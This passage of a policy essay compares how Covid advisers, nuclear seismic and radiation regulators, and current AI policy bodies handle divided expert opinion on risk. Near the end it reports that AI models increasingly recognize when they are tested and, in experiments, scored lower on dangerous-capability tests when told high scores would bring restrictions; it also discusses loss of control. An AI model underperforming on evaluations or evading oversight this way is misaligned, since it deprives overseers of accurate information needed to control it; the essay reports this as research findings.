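The forecast about vaccines mattered most. If no vaccine had been coming, restrictions would only have delayed many infections, and the case for accepting some spread would have been stronger. In November, trials showed that the first vaccines worked very well, and Britain began vaccinating people on December 8. Delaying an infection by a few months could therefore save a life, which supported the Memorandum's position. The vaccines' success did not settle how much schooling children should lose to protect older people, which was not a question for epidemiologists alone.

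Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, had heard some of these arguments before either statement appeared. On September 20 he met a group of dissenting scientists and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. Meanwhile, his official advisers were recommending that he consider a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. Listening to both sides did not give him a way to choose between them, and he changed his mind several times over the following weeks before announcing a second lockdown for England on October 31.

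### A single view for British ministers

Johnson's official scientific advice came mainly from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. Officials wrote the minutes of each meeting as a consensus statement. They adopted this format after a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic recommended giving ministers a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice."

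The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, found that the minutes left out minority opinions that could have been significant (Hallett 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the government, told the inquiry that presenting only one view gives policymakers too few options. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, replied that he and the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, had described the range of opinion when they briefed ministers in person. Hallett notes that this helped only people who attended the briefings or could read an account of them.

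Hallett still concluded that the consensus approach was effective on balance. Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, made a good case to her that a prime minister presented with conflicting opinions would simply ask which one to listen to, and would end up following one person instead of a group that had tested its members' views. Reaching a consensus took at most two extra days. Infections doubling every three and a half days would grow by almost half in two days, but she thought the delay worthwhile.

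Hallett recommended that future minutes state how confident the group is, explain the main uncertainties and offer ministers a menu of options. The IPCC similarly reports its confidence alongside each finding. SAGE had graded its confidence only occasionally, and Whitty agreed that it should have done so from the beginning. During the pandemic, Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, had similarly encouraged her advisers to say when they disagreed and to explain their differences, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

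A consensus can also be wrong. The Institute for Government notes that the inquiry faulted scientists, including Vallance, for advising against an early lockdown. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025) gives the inquiry's modeled estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in the first wave. John Edmunds, one of the government's modelers, told Hallett that his group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether such drastic measures were politically acceptable. The scientists had partly limited their advice to what they guessed ministers would accept, which is one reason to give advisers a clear list of policies to examine.

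The government also had no group like SAGE for economics. In September 2020 a Treasury paper called the costs of a circuit breaker "catastrophic" but did not estimate the economic cost of going without one. The BBC reported that infectious disease specialists dominated SAGE and that the government had no formal way to assess harm to education or mental health. So ministers had a carefully prepared consensus about the virus, but much less help with the harms that the Great Barrington Declaration emphasized.

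Ministers made this harder to see by saying they were "following the science," or words to that effect, at half of their 30 press conferences between March 17 and April 17, 2020. Hallett criticized the phrase because it implied that all scientists agreed and obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions. Kraft makes much the same point about attributing a mask policy to the experts.

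Carl Heneghan, one of the scientists Johnson consulted in September 2020, thinks the inquiry was not critical enough. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) complain that the inquiry blames incorrect scientific advice without asking why the advisers failed to challenge their own assumptions. Recording confidence levels would not solve that problem, because a group that shares a mistaken assumption may be very confident. Hallett's proposal for a public register of experts, open to applications, might help more, since Vallance admitted that the organizers had tended to choose scientists they already knew.

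### What carries over to AI

If infections in an epidemic double every three and a half days, waiting a week multiplies them by four. By comparison, if the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, spending two days reaching a consensus makes almost no difference, but a six-year assessment like the IPCC's would span about ten doublings. An AI advisory group could therefore take the time to record its members' disagreements, as long as it reported in weeks or months. The comparison is loose, because deaths in an epidemic rise roughly in line with infections, but nobody knows how the risk of catastrophe rises with the length of tasks AI can do.

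Epidemics also give officials rapid feedback. Hospital admissions show within a few weeks whether a lockdown is working, so governments can tighten or relax the rules. By the end of 1976 it was fairly clear that swine flu was not spreading. With AI, years without a catastrophe would strengthen the skeptics' case only slowly, and nobody could correct a policy after an existential catastrophe. Even in epidemics, officials can be slow to learn from feedback. The WHO took 21 months to call COVID-19 airborne, while the virus was infecting people worldwide.

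The swine flu advisers could also study the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 and examine the virus in a laboratory. Most of them still differed by up to a factor of ten. AI researchers have no precedents for an AI catastrophe, so their much wider disagreement is not surprising.

Neustadt and Fineberg wanted to separate making a vaccine from injecting it, and the conditional rules proposed for AI make a similar separation. Training inspectors is like ordering the eggs to grow the vaccine, and halting AI development is like vaccinating 200 million people. But the 1976 plan could have relied on a second outbreak to show that the danger was growing, and the two camps may disagree about what would be equivalent evidence for AI.

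## How nuclear policy handled divided experts

People who build a nuclear reactor must decide, decades before an earthquake hits it, how much shaking it has to withstand. They can't wait for a warning, as American officials could have done in 1976 by holding off on swine flu vaccinations until a second outbreak. In the eastern United States, large earthquakes are so rare that experts do not fully understand what causes them. Regulators there needed a hazard estimate for each site, but the experts disagreed about what it should be.

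### Two studies of the same reactors

In the 1980s two groups estimated earthquake hazards for nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 sites for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund, studied most of the same ones. Both relied on the same kind of calculation:

how often shaking exceeds a given strength = sum, over all possible earthquakes, of (how often each one happens × the chance that it shakes the site that hard)

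Experts disagreed about where earthquakes start and how shaking weakens with distance, because they had few large eastern earthquakes to learn from. Livermore questioned individual experts about both and combined their answers. EPRI grouped its earthquake-source specialists into teams and had its own analysts weight the models of shaking.

Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, report that the two studies' mean hazards differed significantly at most sites, while their medians were much closer. One extreme expert can shift a mean much more than a median. Suppose five experts expect dangerous shaking at a site 1, 1, 2, 3 and 100 times in 100,000 years. Their mean is 21.4 and their median is 2. Without the fifth expert, the mean falls to 1.75 and the median only to 1.5. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, too, the mean was far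 above the median, at more than three times its value.

Many engineers blamed Livermore's higher means on one of its five ground-motion experts, whose model predicted much stronger shaking than the others. That was probably only part of the reason. Several follow-up studies did not fully explain the gap, and Budnitz and colleagues concluded that such differences came mainly from how analysts had gathered and combined opinions. The sponsors of their report warned that rigid equal weighting can leave the final hazard "driven by a single outlier input."

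### Asking the experts a different question

Budnitz chaired the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which the NRC, the Energy Department and EPRI set up in 1993. Some of the people involved wanted it to decide between the two studies. The committee instead wrote a procedure for future ones. It did not expect experts to agree on a single correct interpretation, and it thought much of the trouble came from confusion about what they were supposed to be doing. The procedure therefore gives them separate roles:

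1. As proponents, experts argue for particular models, and their colleagues question them.
2. As evaluators, they put advocacy aside and judge how well the evidence supports each serious interpretation, including those they reject.
3. As integrators, they estimate how much credibility the whole informed community would give to each interpretation.
4. A designated person or small team combines these estimates into one distribution and takes responsibility for it.
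5. Independent reviewers examine both the science and the process, preferably while the work is still going on.

The same person may take several roles but must know which one applies at any moment. The final distribution should represent what practitioners call the center, body and range of technically defensible views. The center is the best estimate, the body contains most of the distribution's weight, and the range extends to the most extreme views a competent expert could defend.

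The full procedure is expensive, so the committee defined four levels of study. At the first three, a technical integrator evaluates the range of views, with more outside experts taking part at each level. At the fourth, a facilitator works with a formal panel. Budnitz and colleagues hoped that discussion would usually make it reasonable to weight the panelists equally, because by the end they would all be estimating the state of informed opinion. If equal weights would still misrepresent that opinion, the facilitator may use unequal ones.

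This prevents one stubborn expert from controlling the result, but it gives the facilitator a lot of power. The committee insisted that the facilitator is not a "super-expert" with the last word on the science. Still, someone has to decide whether an unusual opinion is a mistake or an early warning. In 2001, for example, the experts who agreed that rapid ice loss in Antarctica was very unlikely would probably have given a dissenter little weight. A National Academies review panel thought the committee's most important message was that good results depend on choosing experts wisely and facilitating skillfully, both of which are hard to guarantee by following a manual.

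According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, most of the work in such a study would go into handling uncertainty. The procedure also separates uncertainty due to chance, such as the year in which an earthquake strikes, from uncertainty due to ignorance, such as which model of shaking is correct. This is useful because more research can reduce ignorance but not chance. A minister who hears only that the risk from AI is 10% cannot tell how much of that figure more research might change.

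### How well the procedure has worked

The procedure has become part of American regulation. Federal rules require applicants to address the uncertainty in their earthquake estimates, and the NRC published the committee's report in response to that requirement. Regulators and industry have also worked together on later studies instead of commissioning rival ones. The NRC, the Energy Department and EPRI jointly sponsored a new model of eastern earthquake sources, which analysts finished in 2012 using the third level of the procedure. Eastern plants used the model to reassess their earthquake hazards after the Fukushima disaster. A joint study cannot prove that its estimate is right, but it keeps regulators and industry from relying on separate estimates, as they did in the 1980s.

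The process went less smoothly in Switzerland. Nuclear operators there sponsored a study at the fourth level, which in 2004 produced higher hazard estimates than earlier work. Jens-Uwe Klügel, an engineer at one of the plants, argued that the procedure exaggerated the hazard by treating the spread of expert opinion as if it were a measurement. Members of the original committee published a reply. Klügel's employer had an interest in lower estimates, but he identified a real weakness. If experts are unsure because nobody has collected the data, collecting it would help more than describing their opinions better. The operators later paid for a second project to reduce the uncertainty, so the first results did not last the five to ten years the committee had hoped for.

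In another study at the fourth level, for the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, analysts extended the experts' distributions to shaking expected once in a hundred million years. They got ground motions that many seismologists thought the rock could not physically transmit. Each expert's uncertainty had seemed reasonable on its own, and the problem appeared only when the calculation combined them and went far beyond anything anyone had observed.

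Evidence about the procedure's accuracy will accumulate very slowly. Shaking with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year at each of 69 sites would occur at one of them only about once in 145 years. Much of the assessment also comes from people close to the procedure. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) reviewed experience with the two most demanding levels, and two of its five authors had served on the original committee. The record best supports the claim that the procedure gives regulators a documented estimate they can defend. It is much harder to say whether the estimates are closer to the truth than Livermore's or EPRI's.

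### Assuming that every dose does harm

Regulators adopted one cautious assumption about low doses of radiation instead of trying to represent the range of expert opinion. Atomic bomb survivors and other people who received high doses have more cancer, and their risk rises with the dose. At low doses, any effect is too small to distinguish from the cancers people would have had anyway. The NRC puts an American's chance of dying from a solid cancer at about 20%. It calculates that 100 millirem a year, the legal limit for the public, would raise this to 20.35% (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). The average American already receives about 620 millirem a year from natural and human-made sources.

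To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need to follow two groups of about 200,000 people each until they died, and the groups would have to be alike in smoking, diet and everything else that affects cancer risk. At a tenth of the dose, each group would need about 20 million people.

When the NRC revised its rules in 1991, it said that scientists had not firmly established whether low doses of radiation cause cancer. It still adopted the linear no-threshold model, in which harm is proportional to dose down to zero, because nobody had convincingly shown that a safe threshold existed. It also required companies to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when those doses were already below the legal limits.

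Critics of the linear model point out that cells repair damaged DNA, and that the repair may work better at low doses. Steven Biegalski, a nuclear engineer quoted in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), sees "really no evidence" of harm at the current limits. At the public limit, this lack of evidence only weakly supports a threshold, because a study would need hundreds of thousands of people to detect the harm the model predicts. Defenders reply that a threshold would exist only if repair were completely effective, or if a single track of radiation could do no damage. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with dose even at total doses below about 10,000 millirem, though that is still far more than anyone living near a plant receives in a year.

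A regulator could have given each model some weight instead of adopting the cautious one. The NRC suggests $5,200 as a reasonable amount to spend on preventing one rem (1,000 millirem) of exposure to one person. On the linear model, 100 millirem a year for 70 years (7 rem in total) raises the risk of death by 0.35 percentage points, or 0.05 points per rem. Spending $5,200 per rem therefore values a life at about $10 million, the same figure US agencies use elsewhere. An official who thought the linear model had only a 50% chance of being right, and that low doses were otherwise harmless, would spend up to $2,600 per rem.

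So even serious doubt about the model only halves the justified spending. The NRC says companies' own benchmarks are generally well above its figure, so many companies spend more than even the linear model would justify. Much of the excess cost seems to come from the open-ended instruction to keep reducing doses. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the industry's main complaint was that "reasonable" is subjective. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist whom Pappas interviewed, says companies simply drove doses as low as possible.

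### What the 2025 order changed

In 2015, petitioners asked the NRC to abandon the linear model, partly on the theory that low doses of radiation are good for people. The agency refused in 2021, saying that no authoritative scientific body supported using that theory in regulation. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider both the model and ALARA. The order stated that the two "lack sound scientific basis" and directed the agency to consider fixed limits instead (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*).

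The NRC published its proposed rule in July 2026. It kept the linear model, because it found no alternative that experts accepted and that was ready for use in regulation. It also rejected a system based on a safe threshold for cancer. One analysis it cited concluded that any threshold could be no higher than 1 rem, well below the 5 rem that workers may receive each year. But it proposed to remove ALARA from its rules entirely:

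| | Existing rules | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific model | Linear, no threshold | Linear model kept as a partial basis |
| Public limit | 100 millirem a year | Same, with higher limits possible case by case |
| Public doses of 25 to 100 millirem a year | Reduce as far as reasonable | Reduce unless a cost-benefit analysis shows it is not worthwhile |
| Public doses under 25 millirem a year | Reduce as far as reasonable | No further reduction required |

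Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer, told Pappas that public doses are now well below 25 millirem and might not stay there without regulatory pressure. The current objective for exposure from plants' wastewater is 3 millirem a year. Under the linear model, raising a person's yearly dose from 3 to 25 millirem for life would raise their added risk of fatal cancer from about 1 in 10,000 to about 9 in 10,000. The NRC expects the rule to save the industry $9.53 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of one new reactor. The agency also argues that excessive caution may do more harm than the radiation by discouraging nuclear power, but savings this small suggest that ALARA was not the main obstacle to nuclear power.

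The Energy Department already dropped ALARA from its own rules in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The NRC took comments on its proposal until August 31. A schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the final rule for December 31, 2026.

The linear model has let regulators set limits for decades without waiting for a scientific consensus. But the lack of consensus also made ALARA easier to attack when a president wanted to change it, even though no new discovery had shown that low doses were safe. A rule that told AI companies to make their systems "as safe as reasonably achievable" could be vulnerable in the same way. If the rule included a price or a stopping point, as the NRC could have done more firmly with its $5,200 figure, people who doubt the danger would have less reason to attack the whole rule.

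### A risk estimate that claimed too much

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team broke possible accidents into sequences of failures, estimated the probability of each failure, and combined them. They put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to the study's public summary, a hundred reactors were about as likely to kill a thousand people as a meteorite was.

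Critics disputed these figures, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Budnitz, who later chaired the earthquake committee, was a member. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. That March, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so the study's central estimate implied about a 2.5% chance of any core melt in that time.

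One accident does not show that the estimate was badly wrong. Lewis's group also praised the method and wanted the NRC to use it more, and the accident supported that advice. The accident began with a small loss of coolant, which operators then made worse, and Rasmussen's team had identified both small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. A similar analysis of AI could show a minister which failures deserve attention, even if she put little trust in the final probability.

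### A question that calculation could settle

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to start a fusion reaction in its nitrogen that would spread around the world. The physicists who disagreed about this extinction risk had no earlier case to consult, but they agreed that the question turned on whether the reaction would release energy faster than the hot gas lost it, since it could spread only if it did. Hans Bethe soon calculated that the losses would be greater, and his colleagues could check his work.

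Teller and two co-authors wrote a fuller analysis in 1946. They chose assumptions that favored igniting the atmosphere and still found that energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed to a factor of about 1.6, but only at temperatures far beyond what the bombs then under consideration could produce. They also recommended further work because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was thin. That was sensible, since weapons designers later badly misjudged the yield of the Castle Bravo test. Nobody had to average Teller's fear with Bethe's confidence, because both men accepted a calculation that settled the question.

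### What AI researchers would need to share

Earthquake experts agree on the calculation but dispute the numbers that go into it. A facilitator can therefore combine one expert's map of earthquake sources with another's model of shaking and get a meaningful result. Radiation experts likewise start from the same data on high doses and argue about how to extend it to low doses. The AI camps have no common model. One thinks catastrophe requires a chain of unlikely steps, while the other thinks survival does, so a facilitator could not simply combine numbers from each.

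Asking AI experts to act as integrators, who describe the field's views instead of their own, would probably make their answers look closer. Suppose a skeptic at 0.12% judged that informed researchers as a whole give 30% of their confidence to the concerned camp's estimate of 20% and the rest to the skeptics' 0.12%, while a concerned expert put the first share at 60%. The skeptic would report about 6% and the concerned expert about 12%, a twofold difference, whereas their own estimates differ by a factor of about 170. Neither expert's beliefs about AI would have changed, so the minister would have a better account of how opinion is divided but no new evidence about which camp is right.

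A structured study would be more useful on the parts of the problem where researchers share methods, such as how fast AI's abilities are growing or how often safety tests miss a known fault. The camps could jointly sponsor the study and choose its facilitator, as the NRC and EPRI eventually did for earthquakes. Its report could show which parts of the disagreement remained after experts had examined one another's models, and which parts nobody yet knew how to model.

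## How AI policy treats divided experts

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI policy has to a jointly sponsored earthquake study. Governments asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The report describes what experts disagree about and leaves governments to decide what to do. Lawmakers, companies and campaigners have made very different choices about what should happen while the disagreement lasts.

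### Reporting the split

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the procedures for the first report. The writers had to state where experts agree, acknowledge where and why they disagree, and make no policy recommendations. An advisory panel nominated by governments commented on drafts. If its members could not reach consensus, the chair made the final decision, and those who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

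No government can veto a sentence under these rules, whereas governments must approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. But the rules give a lot of power to the chair, Bengio, who belongs to the concerned camp. They also let the governments' nominees, but not the scientists who write the text, record a dissent.

Bengio did recruit people who disagree with him. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include both Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan. Its writers include Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who had taken opposite sides on how much evidence AI policy should require.

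Successive editions have described the disagreement among experts in increasing detail. The experts disagree mainly about "loss of control," in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme cases "highly contentious." The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) reported that some experts thought loss of control was implausible in the next several years, some thought it likely, and some thought it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention.

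Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, trace the disagreement to differing views on what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. This helps a minister, who can put each question to different specialists. However, the summaries of both editions leave out how many experts hold each view, so "some" could mean a tenth of them or half. The minister gets something like Elkin's set of every expert's probability, but with the views described in words instead of given as probabilities.

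The report's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma." AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Bengio and colleagues add that early action can entrench ineffective measures, so a government can't assume a mistake will be easy to correct. They don't say which error would be worse, which is consistent with their promise not to recommend policies.

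The 2025 edition mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. Some early warning systems and risk management frameworks require protective measures when new evidence of danger appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Bengio presents these side by side, but they put the burden of proof on opposite parties. If there is little evidence either way, a company can release its model under the first approach but must wait under the second.

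*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the 2025 edition's passage on loss of control but draws a different lesson, concluding that such varied opinions show a need for better ways of assessing the risk. That is sensible advice for people who fund research, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do before the research is finished.

### The United Nations panel

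In August 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive." It may not consider military AI, so its reports will leave out the catastrophic risks from military uses.

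The resolution does not explain how the panel should settle disagreements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a two-thirds vote when consensus failed, with dissenting opinions noted. Under that rule, if all 40 members voted, 14 could block a finding, but a smaller group could only record its objections. The panel instead issued its first report with a disclaimer that the members affirm a "broad consensus" but don't have to endorse every point, so readers can't tell which members rejected which points.

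The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July, about three months after the panel first met. The panel says its task is to document both consensus and disagreement, and it does this well for economics. For example, it explains that forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ because economists make different assumptions about how quickly businesses will adopt AI and what new work it will create.

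The panel is less informative about catastrophe. In its executive summary, it warns that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes," and that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The summary doesn't indicate how likely such outcomes are or how much experts disagree about them. The panel's examples of questions it can't yet answer confidently include jobs, biological weapons and the environment, but not loss of control. A minister who read only the summary would not learn that some experts consider loss of control implausible. The panel had little time, and a fuller report is due in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

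She also shouldn't treat the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and at least four other members worked on the 2025 International AI Safety Report as writers, advisers or government nominees. The panel's account of the evidence dilemma cites the 2026 edition of Bengio's report.

At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel's mandate would not have allowed it to give that advice. His advice is a political judgment about which side of the evidence dilemma is worse, and someone could accept every finding in the report and still disagree with him.

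The US government opposed the panel. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," an American representative said, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer. The representative added that the Trump administration was concerned about how the members had been chosen. Guterres said the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review. Two of the 40 are Americans. The United States had nominated an official to the advisory panel for Bengio's 2025 edition, but it is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition. The government with the most influence over leading AI companies may therefore not accept either group's account of what experts think.

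Supporters of shared assessments hope these will reduce disagreement as well as describe it. Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* summarizes a discussion in which Brad Smith of Microsoft argued that disagreements often arise because people define the problem differently. This may be true of diplomats, but it was not the main difficulty in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where each camp could summarize the other's arguments well and still barely changed its estimate. Bengio made a more modest case in the same discussion, comparing AI to climate change, where catastrophic outcomes deserve governments' attention even though they are uncertain.

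### Requiring agreement before proceeding

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories, who include Bengio and Hinton, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably." They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

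The statement does not specify who would certify the consensus. The UN panel is an obvious candidate, but its members would then have to judge whether a consensus exists rather than only report experts' views. Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, has also signed the call for a ban. His signature doesn't show that he would misreport his colleagues' views, but skeptics would have a reason to ask for someone else to certify the consensus.

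Much would also depend on the voting rule. The word "broad" suggests that one or two dissenters could not keep the ban in place. Under a two-thirds rule, 14 dissenters out of 40 could. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, 47% put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. They were not judging a particular design for superintelligence, and some might approve a good one. Still, if experts remained about that divided, the ban would stay in place under any reasonable rule.

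Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the proposal because nobody could prove superintelligence safe without building it. He also warned that the proposal would probably give a single authorized organization a monopoly on developing superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, answered that it was not a ban in the usual sense, but a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers say could cause extinction.

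Russell's reply is a good defense of putting the burden of proof on developers, but it doesn't show that they could ever meet it. AI researchers have no calculation like the one that convinced physicists that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Unless they find one, or agree on some other kind of evidence, the ban would be permanent in practice.

If the concerned camp is right, a ban that every country enforced would prevent the catastrophe, but one that some countries ignored might only change who causes it. If the skeptics are right, how much people would lose from a ban depends on how much it covers. In 2023, the median skeptic thought it would be centuries before AI became the main force shaping the future, and people would lose little from a ban on something so distant. But the same skeptics thought AI would probably outperform people at most economically relevant cognitive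 work by 2100. If regulators enforced the ban by restricting systems that could do this work, people would lose most of what the skeptics hope to gain from AI.

### Acting without agreement

Several laws and company decisions impose duties while experts are still divided. The people behind them justify some as precautions and others by what tests show about a model.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, even if nobody has shown that a catastrophe is likely. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, invokes the precautionary principle for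 systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. The Act also created a panel of independent experts who can alert regulators to a dangerous model, so an investigation can start before the field agrees.

The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to measure, but it is an increasingly poor guide to the model's danger. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and this extra computing does not count toward a limit on training.

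California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, relies more on tested capabilities. The largest developers must publish how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. They must also follow their published rules and report serious incidents to the state.

The law draws on a June 2025 report by experts Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. They were uncertain whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but noted that if they are, the consequences of inaction now would be extremely severe. They also argued that governments need not wait for a harm to happen before acting, since people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. They therefore recommended mainly transparency, which imposes little burden and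 which both camps can support.

SB 53's weakness is that companies set their own thresholds, so a developer that agrees with the skeptics could set a high one and still comply. The United Nations panel makes the same complaint about voluntary company policies, which have no standard tests or outside verification. If the concerned camp is right, Californians might get a warning from an incident report, but SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a model.

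Three major proposals from members of Congress would go further, but none was law as of December 4, 2026. Transformer, an AI policy publication, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

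The difference between blocking a model and approving one matters most when evaluators disagree. If officials can only block a model, it stays on the market until they decide it is too dangerous. If they must approve it first, the company can't release it until they decide it is safe enough. The same disagreement could therefore leave a model on the market under one law and keep it off under the other. Any of these laws would also have to take effect in time, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

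Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). No incident prompted it, so it was a precaution rather than a response to a failed test. Amodei also paused the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve, which is closer to making release depend on a test.

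| Measure | What brings it into effect | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Computing used in training, or a decision by regulators | Stated precaution, with tests required afterward |
| SB 53 | Computing used in training, and company revenue | Capabilities, judged by the company's own thresholds |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Plans to release an advanced model | Government approval |
| Anthropic's training delay | The company's own judgment | Stated precaution |
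| Anthropic's release pause | Inadequate misuse filters | Performance of safeguards |

Anthropic loses six weeks if the skeptics are right. Even if the concerned camp is right, the delay helps only as much as the company's security and alignment work improves in that time, because competitors can continue. The AI Futures Project, whose members are generally concerned about AI, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company acting alone can therefore set itself back considerably by taking a precaution that does little to protect the public.

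### Declining to act on contested forecasts

American officials have also argued against precaution. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that leaders at such meetings are often too risk-averse and that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called for testing frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

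Together, these positions amount to a rule that officials should act on dangers they can test for now and give little or no weight to disputed forecasts. Officials following it would treat a 20% estimate from qualified experts much like one from a crank. The rule avoids needless burdens if the skeptics are right, but if the concerned camp is right, it fails unless the tests reveal the danger early enough. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

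Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful argument for not restricting AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from unpredictable harms. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because one failure there could affect everyone and fewer people would be working on defenses. Unlike Vance, they treat the uncertainty itself as a reason to act, and they want governments to gather more evidence.

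Resilience is useful whichever camp's forecast is right. Bengio and colleagues also support it, because other protections will sometimes fail. Their examples include strengthening critical infrastructure and preparing institutions for new threats. A hospital that can run without its computer network is safer whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI system. If the skeptics are right, such measures would probably still repay much of their cost by limiting ordinary accidents and attacks.

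Experts disagree about whether resilience can replace restrictions. Resilience limits damage and helps people recover, but Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Better defenses might still stop an AI system before that point. Narayanan and Kapoor think such defenses, together with the slow spread of AI through the economy, will be enough. If they are wrong, a government that had relied on resilience alone would be unable to try restrictions afterward.
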